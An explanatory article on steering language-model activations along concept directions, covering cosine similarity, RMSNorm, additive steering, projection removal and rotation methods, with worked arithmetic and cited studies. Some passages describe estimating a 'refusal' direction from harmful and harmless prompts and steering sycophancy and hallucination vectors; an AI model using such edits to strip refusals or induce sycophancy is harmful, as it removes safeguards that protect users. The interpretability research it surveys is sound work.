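# Editing and steering concepts along directions in latent space, and the role of cosine similarity

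## Background: concepts as directions, and what cosine similarity measures

A neural network converts its input into long lists of numbers and computes with those lists. Editing in latent space means changing one of these lists partway through the computation to change the output, for example to make a chatbot's reply more cheerful or the face in a generated portrait older. The technique relies on the observation that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible lists, so moving a list along the direction for cheerfulness tends to produce more cheerful text. Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely a list points along a given direction.

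Researchers disagree about how to steer a latent vector along a concept direction. Some add the direction to the vector, some rotate the vector toward the direction without changing the vector's length, and some move it along a curved path. The disagreement stems from doubts about whether length matters and whether cosine similarity tracks meaning at all. These methods all use the same few geometric ideas, though, and most of them can be pictured in three dimensions.

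### Vectors inside two models

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea of representing a word's meaning as a vector to 1957 work by Osgood and colleagues, who gave each word three ratings: how pleasant it is, how intense the emotion is, and how much control it suggests. For example, the vector for "courageous" was (8.0, 5.5, 7.4) and the vector for "heartbreak" was (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). People chose the meaning of each of these coordinates in advance. The coordinates of a learned vector have no such clear interpretation, which is one reason to look for concepts in directions that involve many coordinates.

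Language models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector for each one. In Llama 3 8B, that vector has 4,096 dimensions and passes through 32 layers, each of which updates it, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. A prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Activations lie in a latent space, which *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines for each layer as the vector space that the layer's outputs span.

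CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, represents a whole image or caption as a single vector, called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text. A linear map then projects each result into a shared space, where it is scaled to length one. Training computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of N pairs, raising it for the N true pairs and lowering it for the N² − N false ones. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs and more than a billion false ones. In an example from *Generative Models* (2026), a picture of a cat and the text "a photo of a cat" end up with very similar embeddings.

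CLIP's training directly adjusted the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings. Llama 3 was trained mainly to predict the next token, an objective that does not involve the cosine between an activation and a concept. If cosines turn out to be informative inside a language model, that is an empirical finding about the model rather than a consequence of its design.

### Norm, dot product and cosine

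Take two vectors, x = (1, 2, 2) and y = (2, 1, 2). The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

‖x‖ = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3

The norm of y is also 3. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

x · y = (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 8

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) = 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89

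Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is about 27 degrees here. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths because the dot product grows with length. Multiplying y by ten raises the dot product from 8 to 80 but leaves the cosine at 0.89. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why this matters with vectors that count how often a word occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer". In their table, "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). Frequent words have longer vectors because their counts are higher, and the vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital". The cosine between those two is still 0.996, compared with 0.018 between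 "information" and "cherry".

Dividing a vector by its norm gives a unit vector, which has length one. Unit vectors form the unit sphere and differ only in direction, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity. CLIP's embeddings all lie on this sphere, but language-model activations do not, so comparing activations by cosine similarity treats their lengths as irrelevant. Ignoring length was sensible for word frequency, but it needs to be justified in other cases.

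### Estimating a concept direction

A concept, in Schwalbe's usage, is any notion that natural language can describe, such as "striped", "bearded" or "rainy". The simplest way to find a direction for one is to compare averages. Collect examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, run both groups through the model, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token for each. Average each group, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to length one:

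s = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average vector for examples with the concept, and μ₋ is the average for examples without it. Suppose two examples with the concept have vectors (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2), and two without it have (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). The averages are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and their difference is (2, 0, 0). Scaled to length 1, this gives the concept direction s = (1, 0, 0).

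In practice, researchers estimate a concept's direction from a few hundred examples. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) drew 256 pairs of positive and negative completions for each concept and took the activation at the last token of the prompt. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) estimated a direction for refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline a request. They compared the model's activations on 416 harmful instructions and 512 harmless ones at two points in every block. This gave them many candidate directions, and they kept the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others.

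Averaging smooths out variation within each group, and subtraction removes what the two groups share. The result contains every average difference between the groups, including those unrelated to the intended concept. For example, harmful instructions from one dataset and everyday instructions from another also differ in subject and phrasing, so a direction labelled "refusal" will include some of those differences. Closely matched pairs reduce this problem, but subtraction cannot separate the concept from features that usually occur with it.

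A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts whether the concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Its weights form a vector, which gives a second estimate of the concept's direction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activation contains the information in an easily accessible form, but finding out whether the model uses that information requires changing the activation and observing the output.

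### Splitting a vector into length, score and the rest

Given a concept direction s, any activation x separates into parts that an edit can change independently. Aparin and Gaintseva set it out as follows. Let r = ‖x‖ be the norm and u = x / r the same vector scaled to length one. The concept score is c = u · s, which is just the cosine similarity between x and s. Subtracting c s from u leaves a remainder perpendicular to s, and by Pythagoras the length of that remainder is √(1 − c²). Scale it to length one and call it v. Putting the pieces back together gives

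x = r (c s + √(1 − c²) v)

For x = (1, 2, 2) and s = (1, 0, 0), the norm is r = 3 and the concept score is c = 1/3. The remainder (0, 2/3, 2/3) has length 0.943, so v = (0, 0.707, 0.707). Then 3 × (0.333 s + 0.943 v) gives (1, 2, 2). The formula needs no v when x points exactly along or against s.

In a language model, v holds nearly all the information in x, including the topic, the grammar, the language of the text and the position in the sentence. If c is 0.1, the coefficient on v is still 0.995. An edit meant to change one concept should change c and leave v alone. It is less clear what should happen to r, and methods differ on this. Adding a multiple of s to x preserves v but generally changes both c and r, whereas rotating x toward s changes c and keeps r fixed.

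The product r c is also common. It equals x · s, the component of x along the concept direction, and unlike c, it scales with the norm of x. Two activations can therefore have the same r c but quite different concept scores. A reported "projection" may mean either r c or c.

### Why unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular

A concept score (cosine similarity) of 0.1 is a strong signal in thousands of dimensions, because two random directions almost never have a cosine that large. In three dimensions the same score would be negligible, since it corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, close to a right angle.

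*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the full argument. If we pick a unit vector at random, with every direction equally likely, its squared coordinates add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d, where d is the dimension. For any fixed direction, we can rotate the axes so that the first one lies along it. The cosine between the random vector and the fixed direction is then the random vector's first coordinate. Its average is 0 and its average square is 1/d, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. For Llama 3 8B, where d = 4096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

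| Dimension | Standard deviation of a random cosine | A cosine of 0.1, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.2 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 2.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 6.4 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 12.8 |

In many dimensions, the cosines between random vectors roughly follow a bell curve, and at 4,096 dimensions fewer than one in a billion falls outside ±0.1. A cosine of 0.1 means that 1% of the vector's squared length lies along the concept direction, which is about 41 times the average share for a direction in that space. The same cosine is much weaker evidence of a real relationship in a smaller space. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search models, works with 768 dimensions and treats cosines within three standard deviations of zero, about ±0.108, as compatible with chance.

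A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A bound in an exercise of *Mathematics of Data Science* implies that among a million random directions in such a space, every pair will very probably have a cosine below 0.16 in absolute value. A model could therefore use far more concept directions than it has dimensions, and still change one concept with little effect on any other particular concept. Vu and Nguyen cite this idea, known as the superposition hypothesis, as a reason to expect that a well-aimed edit will leave other features mostly unchanged.

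All of this assumes that vectors are spread evenly in every direction, which real activations and embeddings are not. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√d behaviour for random vectors whose average is zero, but cosines can be much larger when the average is not zero. Suppose every vector in a collection is the sum of one shared component of length one and an independent random component of length one. The random parts are almost perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, so the dot product of any two vectors is about 1 while each has a squared norm of about 2. Their cosine is therefore about 0.5, even though they share only the component common to the whole collection. The mean-difference estimate avoids part of this problem because the subtraction cancels any component common to both groups, but the problem still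 affects a concept score computed from a raw activation.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* computes a fairer baseline from the data themselves. It takes the displacement from the embedding of each human-written passage to that of its machine-written counterpart, randomly chooses whether to reverse each one, and recomputes the average cosine similarity. It repeats this 1,000 times. The reversals preserve the displacements' lengths and the uneven geometry of the space, and remove only a consistent orientation from human to machine. If the observed average is higher than nearly all of the recomputed ones, the uneven geometry cannot explain it.

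### The residual stream and RMSNorm

It remains to say where in a language model these vectors sit and what the model does with their length. Llama 3 is a transformer, an architecture built from repeated blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector for each token as a residual stream: the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. With h for the stream, one block performs two additions:

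h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

The attention layer also takes in the streams of earlier tokens. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever enters it stays there until a later layer adds its negative. A vector that a researcher inserts at layer 10 is, by default, still part of the sum at layer 30. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The rotation would change individual coordinates but not norms or cosines, which is a decent argument for using norms and cosines to describe activations.

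The additions have a side effect: the stream tends to get longer from layer to layer, as Vu and Nguyen measured in the model Qwen2.5-7B. A normalization step, written Norm above, keeps this growth from upsetting the layers. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper replacement for an earlier method that also subtracted the mean. It divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain gᵢ:

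RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

With the gains set to 1, consider x = (1, 2, 2) again. The mean of the squares is 9/3 = 3, so RMS(x) = 1.732 and the output is (0.577, 1.155, 1.155). A vector ten times as long, (10, 20, 20), has a root mean square of 17.32 and gives the same output. Multiplying a vector by any positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, so the factor cancels in the division. Before multiplication by the gains, every output has length √d, which is 64 in Llama 3 8B. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero (*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶), so in practice the two outputs differ very slightly.

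The gains change angles because they stretch some coordinates more than others. With gains of (2, 1, 1), the cosine between x and the first axis rises from 0.33 before normalization to 0.58 after it. Concept scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable. Aparin and Gaintseva work on the residual stream itself, while Vu and Nguyen work on the outputs of the normalization layers.

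Vu and Nguyen conclude from RMSNorm that direction, not magnitude, is the basic unit of representation. That is right for the input to any single layer, but the layer's output is added to the unnormalized vector in the stream, so length still matters there. For example, the two vectors above are the same after RMSNorm, so a layer produces the same output for both. If that output is (3, 0, 0), the short vector becomes (4, 2, 2), and its cosine with the first axis rises from 0.33 to 0.82. The long one becomes (13, 20, 20), and its cosine rises only to 0.42. The next layer therefore receives two quite different directions.

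## The case for adding a concept direction

The simplest way to move an activation x along a concept direction s is to add a multiple of s to it while the model runs. This edit, called additive steering, replaces x with x + a s, where the coefficient a sets the strength. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes this as the idea that a model represents high-level concepts linearly, as directions in some space of vectors. Its examples include whether a text is in French or English, and whether the person in it is male or female.

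Park and colleagues found that people use the phrase for different claims. One is that pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", differ by parallel vectors. Another is that a linear probe can read the concept from an activation. Steering needs a third claim, that adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, also assume that the direction for a concept such as love versus hate stays about the same across a broad class of inputs. Otherwise, every prompt would need its own vector.

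The term "linear representation hypothesis" has spread quickly, but researchers have not agreed on its meaning. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They separate a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, on which some features are. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state each claim for one feature, in one layer of one model, on one dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a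 family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same. Additive steering can rely on a modest version, such as the one in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), on which adding an attribute's direction raises the probability that the attribute is present.

### From word analogies to activations

The hypothesis grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks to predict words from nearby words, which gave each word a single vector. They then used the vectors to answer analogy questions. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed

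biggest − big + small

and searched for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. With well-trained vectors, the answer was "smallest". They also cite an earlier result in which king − man + woman came out closest to queen.

Their test set had 8,869 questions about meaning, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. Answers had to match exactly, so synonyms counted as wrong. Their skip-gram network, which predicts the neighbors of a given word, correctly answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. An older recurrent network with vectors of the same size correctly answered 9% and 36%.

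These scores can overstate how consistent the offsets are. The search excludes the words in the question, so it cannot return "small". If the offset from "big" to "biggest" is short compared with the word vectors, the sum lands close to "small", and the search returns the nearest other word. That may well be "smallest", even if the offset points in a useless direction. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) argues for this reason that relying on cosine similarity mixes up consistent offsets with irrelevant facts about which words are neighbors. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, reply that a flawed test does not settle whether the regularities exist. The results also depend heavily on the questions. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one.

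Park and colleagues ran a more direct test on a large language model, Llama 2 7B, which has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. They used pairs of words for 27 concepts, including verb forms, translations and male–female pairs. For each pair, they tested whether the difference between the two words' output vectors pointed the same way as the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The differences lined up much better than those of 100,000 random pairs for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

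Output vectors represent single tokens, but the activations inside a running model depend on all the text so far. Turner and colleagues applied the same subtraction to activations and called the method activation addition. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations entering a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it at the same layer while the model processed a user's prompt, starting at the first token. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no training. After "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful". For such demonstrations, they picked the most striking of three completions.

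The measurements are better evidence. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing words about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Another experiment tested whether OPT and Llama 3 8B could continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. A separate classifier determined whether they succeeded, and another language model measured the text's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder to predict.

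| Model and change of sentiment | Success without steering | Success with steering | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, negative to positive | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| OPT, positive to negative | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, negative to positive | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, positive to negative | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Steering worked in all four cases, and perplexity rose to 1.5 to 2.7 times its original value. Part of that rise may be harmless, since a review that turns from contempt to praise is hard to predict even when it is well written. Instructing OPT in the prompt did worse on negative reviews, with a 36.5% success rate and a perplexity of 50.9.

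Turner and colleagues were surprised that adding activations from one prompt to those of another could steer a model at all. Training does not prepare a model for this, and in most programs, adding numbers to roughly chosen memory locations would produce nonsense. They take this as evidence that the model represents features as directions and uses them, at least on the prompts they examined. They also list steering vectors that failed.

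A single pair of prompts gives a noisy estimate, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead. Each pair repeated the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and the researchers took the difference between the activations at that letter. They added the average difference at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for hallucination (making things up) raised the average probability of answers that matched the behavior from 0.54 to 0.78 on 50 new questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worked less well. Adding it lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability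 to 0.56. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form writing worse, so the researchers kept them small.

### Why adding works at the last step

The best argument for addition comes from how a language model chooses its next token. The model computes a final vector z and takes its dot product with the output vector u of each token. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, making each token's probability proportional to exp(z · u). For any two tokens, the constant of proportionality cancels:

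log [P(queen) / P(king)] = z · (u_queen − u_king)

The left-hand side is the log-odds between the two words. Now replace z with z + a s. The log-odds rise by

a s · (u_queen − u_king)

This amount does not depend on z, so the addition shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt. If the dot product of s with the difference is 0.5 and a is 2, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That would raise "queen" from 10% of the two words' combined probability to 23%, or from 50% to 73%.

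The same formula shows when adding a direction leaves other concepts unchanged. If s is perpendicular to u_King − u_king, adding it does not change the odds of a capital letter. Park and colleagues prove a general version for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language. They show that adding the right vector raises the probability of the target concept without changing the probabilities of the others. They derive this vector using a causal inner product, which replaces the ordinary dot product, and it need not equal the difference between "queen" and "king".

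They tried this on the fragment "Long live the", which Llama 2 7B would most likely complete with "king". As they increased the strength of the male-to-female vector from 0 to 0.2, "queen" became the most likely next word. At 0.3 "king" was no longer among the top five, which were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". In a related test, the vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king", as the theorem predicts.

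### Where the argument stops

In a Llama model, z is not the residual stream itself. A final RMSNorm rescales the stream first, and z is the result. If a researcher adds a s to the stream x before this step, the log-odds become

√d (x · Δ + a s · Δ) / ‖x + a s‖

where Δ is the difference between the two output vectors, d is the dimension, and the learned gains are set to 1 for simplicity. The denominator depends on both x and a. The shift therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and it levels off as a grows, because the log-odds approach √d s · Δ.

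As a side effect, the division brings the odds between words unrelated to the concept closer to even. Suppose the addition lengthens the stream from 10 to 11.6. For two words whose difference is perpendicular to s, the log-odds are multiplied by 10/11.6, or about 0.86. Log-odds of 4, which favor one word by about 55 to 1, fall to 3.4, or about 31 to 1.

The theorem applies even less directly to an addition in an earlier layer, which affects the model's output in two ways. The stream carries a s forward, and every later layer also takes the altered stream as input, which changes what that layer adds. Attention and MLP layers are not linear, so this indirect effect depends on the prompt and need not be proportional to a. It could even push the log-odds in the wrong direction.

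Lee and colleagues point out that the theorems of Park and others cover only the last layer, while experiments find that steering tends to work best in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, the best layer for several concepts was the 15th. Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects in Llama 2 7B Chat at and around layer 13. One plausible explanation is that later layers can adapt the rest of the sentence to an early edit, but Lee and colleagues regard the mismatch as an open problem. The log-odds argument therefore makes it plausible that adding a direction in the middle of a model will work, but doesn't prove it, so the case for doing so rests on experiments.

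### What addition does to the concept score

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write in Spanish instead of French. She estimates s from the activations on matched Spanish and French texts, then chooses a layer and a coefficient. As the model writes, she adds s, multiplied by that coefficient, to each new token's activation at that layer. Every token gets the same vector, but their concept scores change by different amounts.

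Recall that an activation with norm r and concept score c splits into a part along s and a part along a perpendicular direction v:

x = r c s + r √(1 − c²) v

Adding a s changes only the part along s:

x + a s = (r c + a) s + r √(1 − c²) v

By Pythagoras, the squared norm is now (r c + a)² + r² (1 − c²), which simplifies to r² + 2 a r c + a². Dividing the part along s by the new norm gives the new score:

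new score = (r c + a) / √(r² + 2 a r c + a²)

With a = 5, a token with r = 10 and c = 0.1 has its part along s grow from 1 to 6. Its norm rises to √(100 + 10 + 25) = 11.6, so its score rises from 0.1 to 0.52. For a token with r = 40 and the same initial score, the part along s grows from 4 to 9 and the norm rises from 40 to 40.8, so the score rises only to 0.22. The table gives the results for other coefficients.

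| Coefficient a | Score, r = 10 | Norm, r = 10 | Score, r = 40 | Norm, r = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.37 | 10.7 | −0.03 | 39.8 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 11.6 | 0.22 | 40.8 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 23.2 | 0.52 | 46.5 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 52.0 | 0.80 | 67.1 |

With c fixed, the new score depends only on the ratio a/r, which is why a = 20 does to the longer activation what a = 5 does to the shorter one. Solving the formula for a gives the coefficient that produces a chosen score t:

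a = r (t √(1 − c²) / √(1 − t²) − c)

Reaching a score of 0.5 takes a coefficient of 4.7 for the token with norm 10 and 19 for the token with norm 40. A fixed coefficient large enough to move long activations may therefore swamp short ones. Since the norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, a coefficient that suits layer 10 may be too weak at layer 25.

The component along s, r c, rose by exactly 5 in both tokens, so a defender of addition can argue that they were treated equally. That is fair if the component encodes the concept. But the next layer receives the stream after RMSNorm, which divides out the length, so its input contains much more of the Spanish direction for the short activation than for the long one.

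Coefficients from different papers are not comparable, because some researchers scale the direction to length one before multiplying it and others don't. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the average difference without rescaling it, so their multiplier of 1 may correspond to a large value of a on a direction of length one.

### Removing a component

Projection removal uses the same direction to delete a concept rather than to strengthen it. The steps are to take the dot product of x with s, multiply s by the result, and subtract:

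x − (x · s) s

For x = (1, 2, 2) and s = (1, 0, 0), the dot product is 1, and removing the projection gives (0, 2, 2). This reduces the concept score to zero and the norm from 3 to 2.83. In general, the norm falls from r to r √(1 − c²), a loss of only 0.5% when c is 0.1. Projection removal is additive steering with a = −r c, so the coefficient adapts to each activation. A fixed coefficient removes too much from some activations and too little from others. In the table, subtracting 5 changes the shorter activation's cosine similarity from 0.10 to −0.37.

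A component of zero along a concept direction does not always mean that the concept is absent. Suppose s points from masculine to feminine grammatical gender, and activations have an average component along s of 6 for masculine nouns and 10 for feminine ones. The neutral value is then 8. Removing the whole component sets it to 0, which is further toward the masculine end than the masculine average. Subtracting (x · s − 8) s from each activation x would instead set the component to 8 for every noun. Removal can also be incomplete, because the model may encode gender partly in other directions and later layers can write the component back into the residual stream.

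### Which estimate of the direction to add

These formulas describe what happens along s, whatever s represents. If s is a poor estimate of the concept, the concept score will change as calculated, but the output may not change as intended. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that even a pair such as "king" and "queen" is ambiguous. The words differ in gender, but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards.

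Nguyen and Leng's own estimator, SAND, takes the activation difference for each pair of examples, scales each difference to length one, adds them up, and uses the direction of the sum. An ordinary mean difference skips the scaling, so pairs with long differences count for more. If one pair differs by (10, 0) and another by (0, 1), the mean difference points along (0.995, 0.100), almost entirely along the first difference, while SAND gives (0.707, 0.707). Nguyen and Leng derive the method by assuming that the scaled differences scatter around the true direction according to the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve on the unit sphere. Under that assumption, SAND gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the direction that makes the observed differences most probable.

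They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They used both methods to estimate directions for male to female, lowercase to uppercase, and French to Spanish from lists of word pairs. They then added each direction to the last layer of Llama 2 7B with a strength of 10, on 15 prompts whose most likely next word was "king", and measured the average change in the odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

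SAND's female direction raised the odds of "queen", and its uppercase direction raised the odds of "King". The corresponding PCA directions lowered those odds. This may be a minor problem, because PCA finds a line without determining which way along it is positive, so changing the sign could fix it. PCA's French-to-Spanish direction had a more serious problem. It should have affected neither pair of odds, but it pushed the model toward capital letters, and reversing its sign would only push the model toward lowercase letters instead. SAND's French-to-Spanish direction changed the odds only slightly.

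This is good evidence that a careless choice of estimator can produce a direction for the wrong concept, but it is weaker evidence for SAND in particular. Nguyen and Leng did not include the ordinary mean difference in this steering test, and elsewhere they found that mean-difference directions had high cosine similarity to SAND's. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mean difference and PCA gave similar vectors, so PCA's failure here probably depends on the concept and the examples. SAND's advantage over PCA was also much smaller when Nguyen and Leng used directions to read truthfulness from activations. Across three Llama 2 chat models, average accuracy on a set of misleading questions was 62.3% with SAND and 60.7% with PCA.

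### Developers' studies of their own models

Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's released models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. Increasing the bridge feature's activation turned the model's output toward the bridge, which is causal evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

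Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally. According to Anthropic's summary, they listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and asked the model to write short stories in which characters felt each one. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations, and extracted a vector for each emotion. On a large, varied collection of other documents, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. This shows that the vectors generalize beyond the stories that produced them but, like a probe's accuracy, does not show whether they affect the model's behavior.

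## The case for rotating toward a direction at fixed length

Unlike addition, rotation changes an activation's concept score without changing its norm. With r for the norm, s for the concept direction and v for the perpendicular unit vector that holds everything else, Aparin and Gaintseva give a general formula for rotating an activation x to a new score c′:

r (c′ s + √(1 − c′²) v)

The result has norm r because s and v are perpendicular unit vectors and their squared coefficients sum to one. Rotation methods differ mainly in how they choose c′ and which activations they rotate.

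### The argument from normalization layers

Because RMSNorm divides out an activation's length, two activations that differ only in length give the next layer the same input. Vu and Nguyen conclude that steering should change only direction. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) makes the same argument.

Measurements of natural activations fit this view. In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) found that within each layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, activations have roughly equal norms whether they come from desirable or undesirable answers. You et al. found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average norms for correct and incorrect answers differed by less than 1% at every layer. If the norm barely differs between truthful and untruthful answers, there is no obvious reason to change it when steering toward truthfulness.

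Addition changes it anyway, and by a larger proportion for short activations than for long ones.

This argument has a gap, because an addition and a rotation that reach the same concept score give the next layer exactly the same input. The extra length matters only once that layer's output is added to the residual stream, since the same output changes the direction of a longer vector less. A large addition therefore weakens the influence of every later layer. This could explain why strong additive steering produces incoherent text, but that doesn't follow from RMSNorm alone.

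Vu and Nguyen show that adding a multiple of s to x and then restoring the original norm is exactly a rotation in the plane that contains x and s. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses this rescaling as one of several safeguards against a loss of fluency in additive steering.

Adding the direction with a fixed coefficient of 5 raised the cosine similarity from 0.1 to 0.52 for the activation of norm 10, but only to 0.22 for the activation of norm 40. Rotating both by the same angle gives them the same new cosine similarity. A researcher can also use one angle in layers with very different norms, whereas a coefficient needs retuning and has no natural upper limit.

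### Householder pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen proposed an early method of this kind in September 2024. They wanted to turn activations from false answers toward those from true answers. Calculating a full rotation matrix for each activation would have taken a lot of compute, so they used a reflection followed by a correction.

For each layer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish the activations of true and false answers. The probe had no constant term, so the boundary between its two predictions passed through the origin. Let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. Reflecting an activation across the boundary gives

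x* = x − 2 (x · w) w

This reverses the component along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If w = (1, 0, 0), the activation (−1, 2, 2) becomes (1, 2, 2), and both have norm 3.

A reflection takes a score of −0.3 to 0.3, but a score of −0.01 only to 0.01. Pham and Nguyen therefore trained a second small network to predict how far each activation should turn, from 0 to 180 degrees. If γ is the predicted angle and φ is the angle between x and x*, the edited activation is

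[sin(φ − γ) x + sin(γ) x*] / sin(φ)

The edited activation lies in the plane of x and x*, at an angle γ from x, and has the same norm as x. The method edits only activations that the probe classifies as false, in the five layers where the probe is most accurate.

The evaluation used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The MC1 score is the share of questions on which a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to any incorrect one. With the method, the score rose from 29.6% to 51.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 36.4% to 52.3% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. For Mistral 7B Instruct, it rose only from 54.3% to 55.0%, much less than the standard error of about 2.5 points. Reflection without the learned angle scored 30.1% on Llama 2, so almost all of that model's gain came from predicting the rotation angle.

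Inference-time intervention (ITI), an additive method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, reached 33.7% on Llama 2. That comparison favors the rotation method, which had two trained networks per layer, while ITI added a difference between averages. Pham and Nguyen also trained a network to predict a separate vector to add to each activation, and it reached 33.7% too. This comparison is fairer, although predicting thousands of coordinates from fewer than 400 training questions is much harder than predicting one angle.

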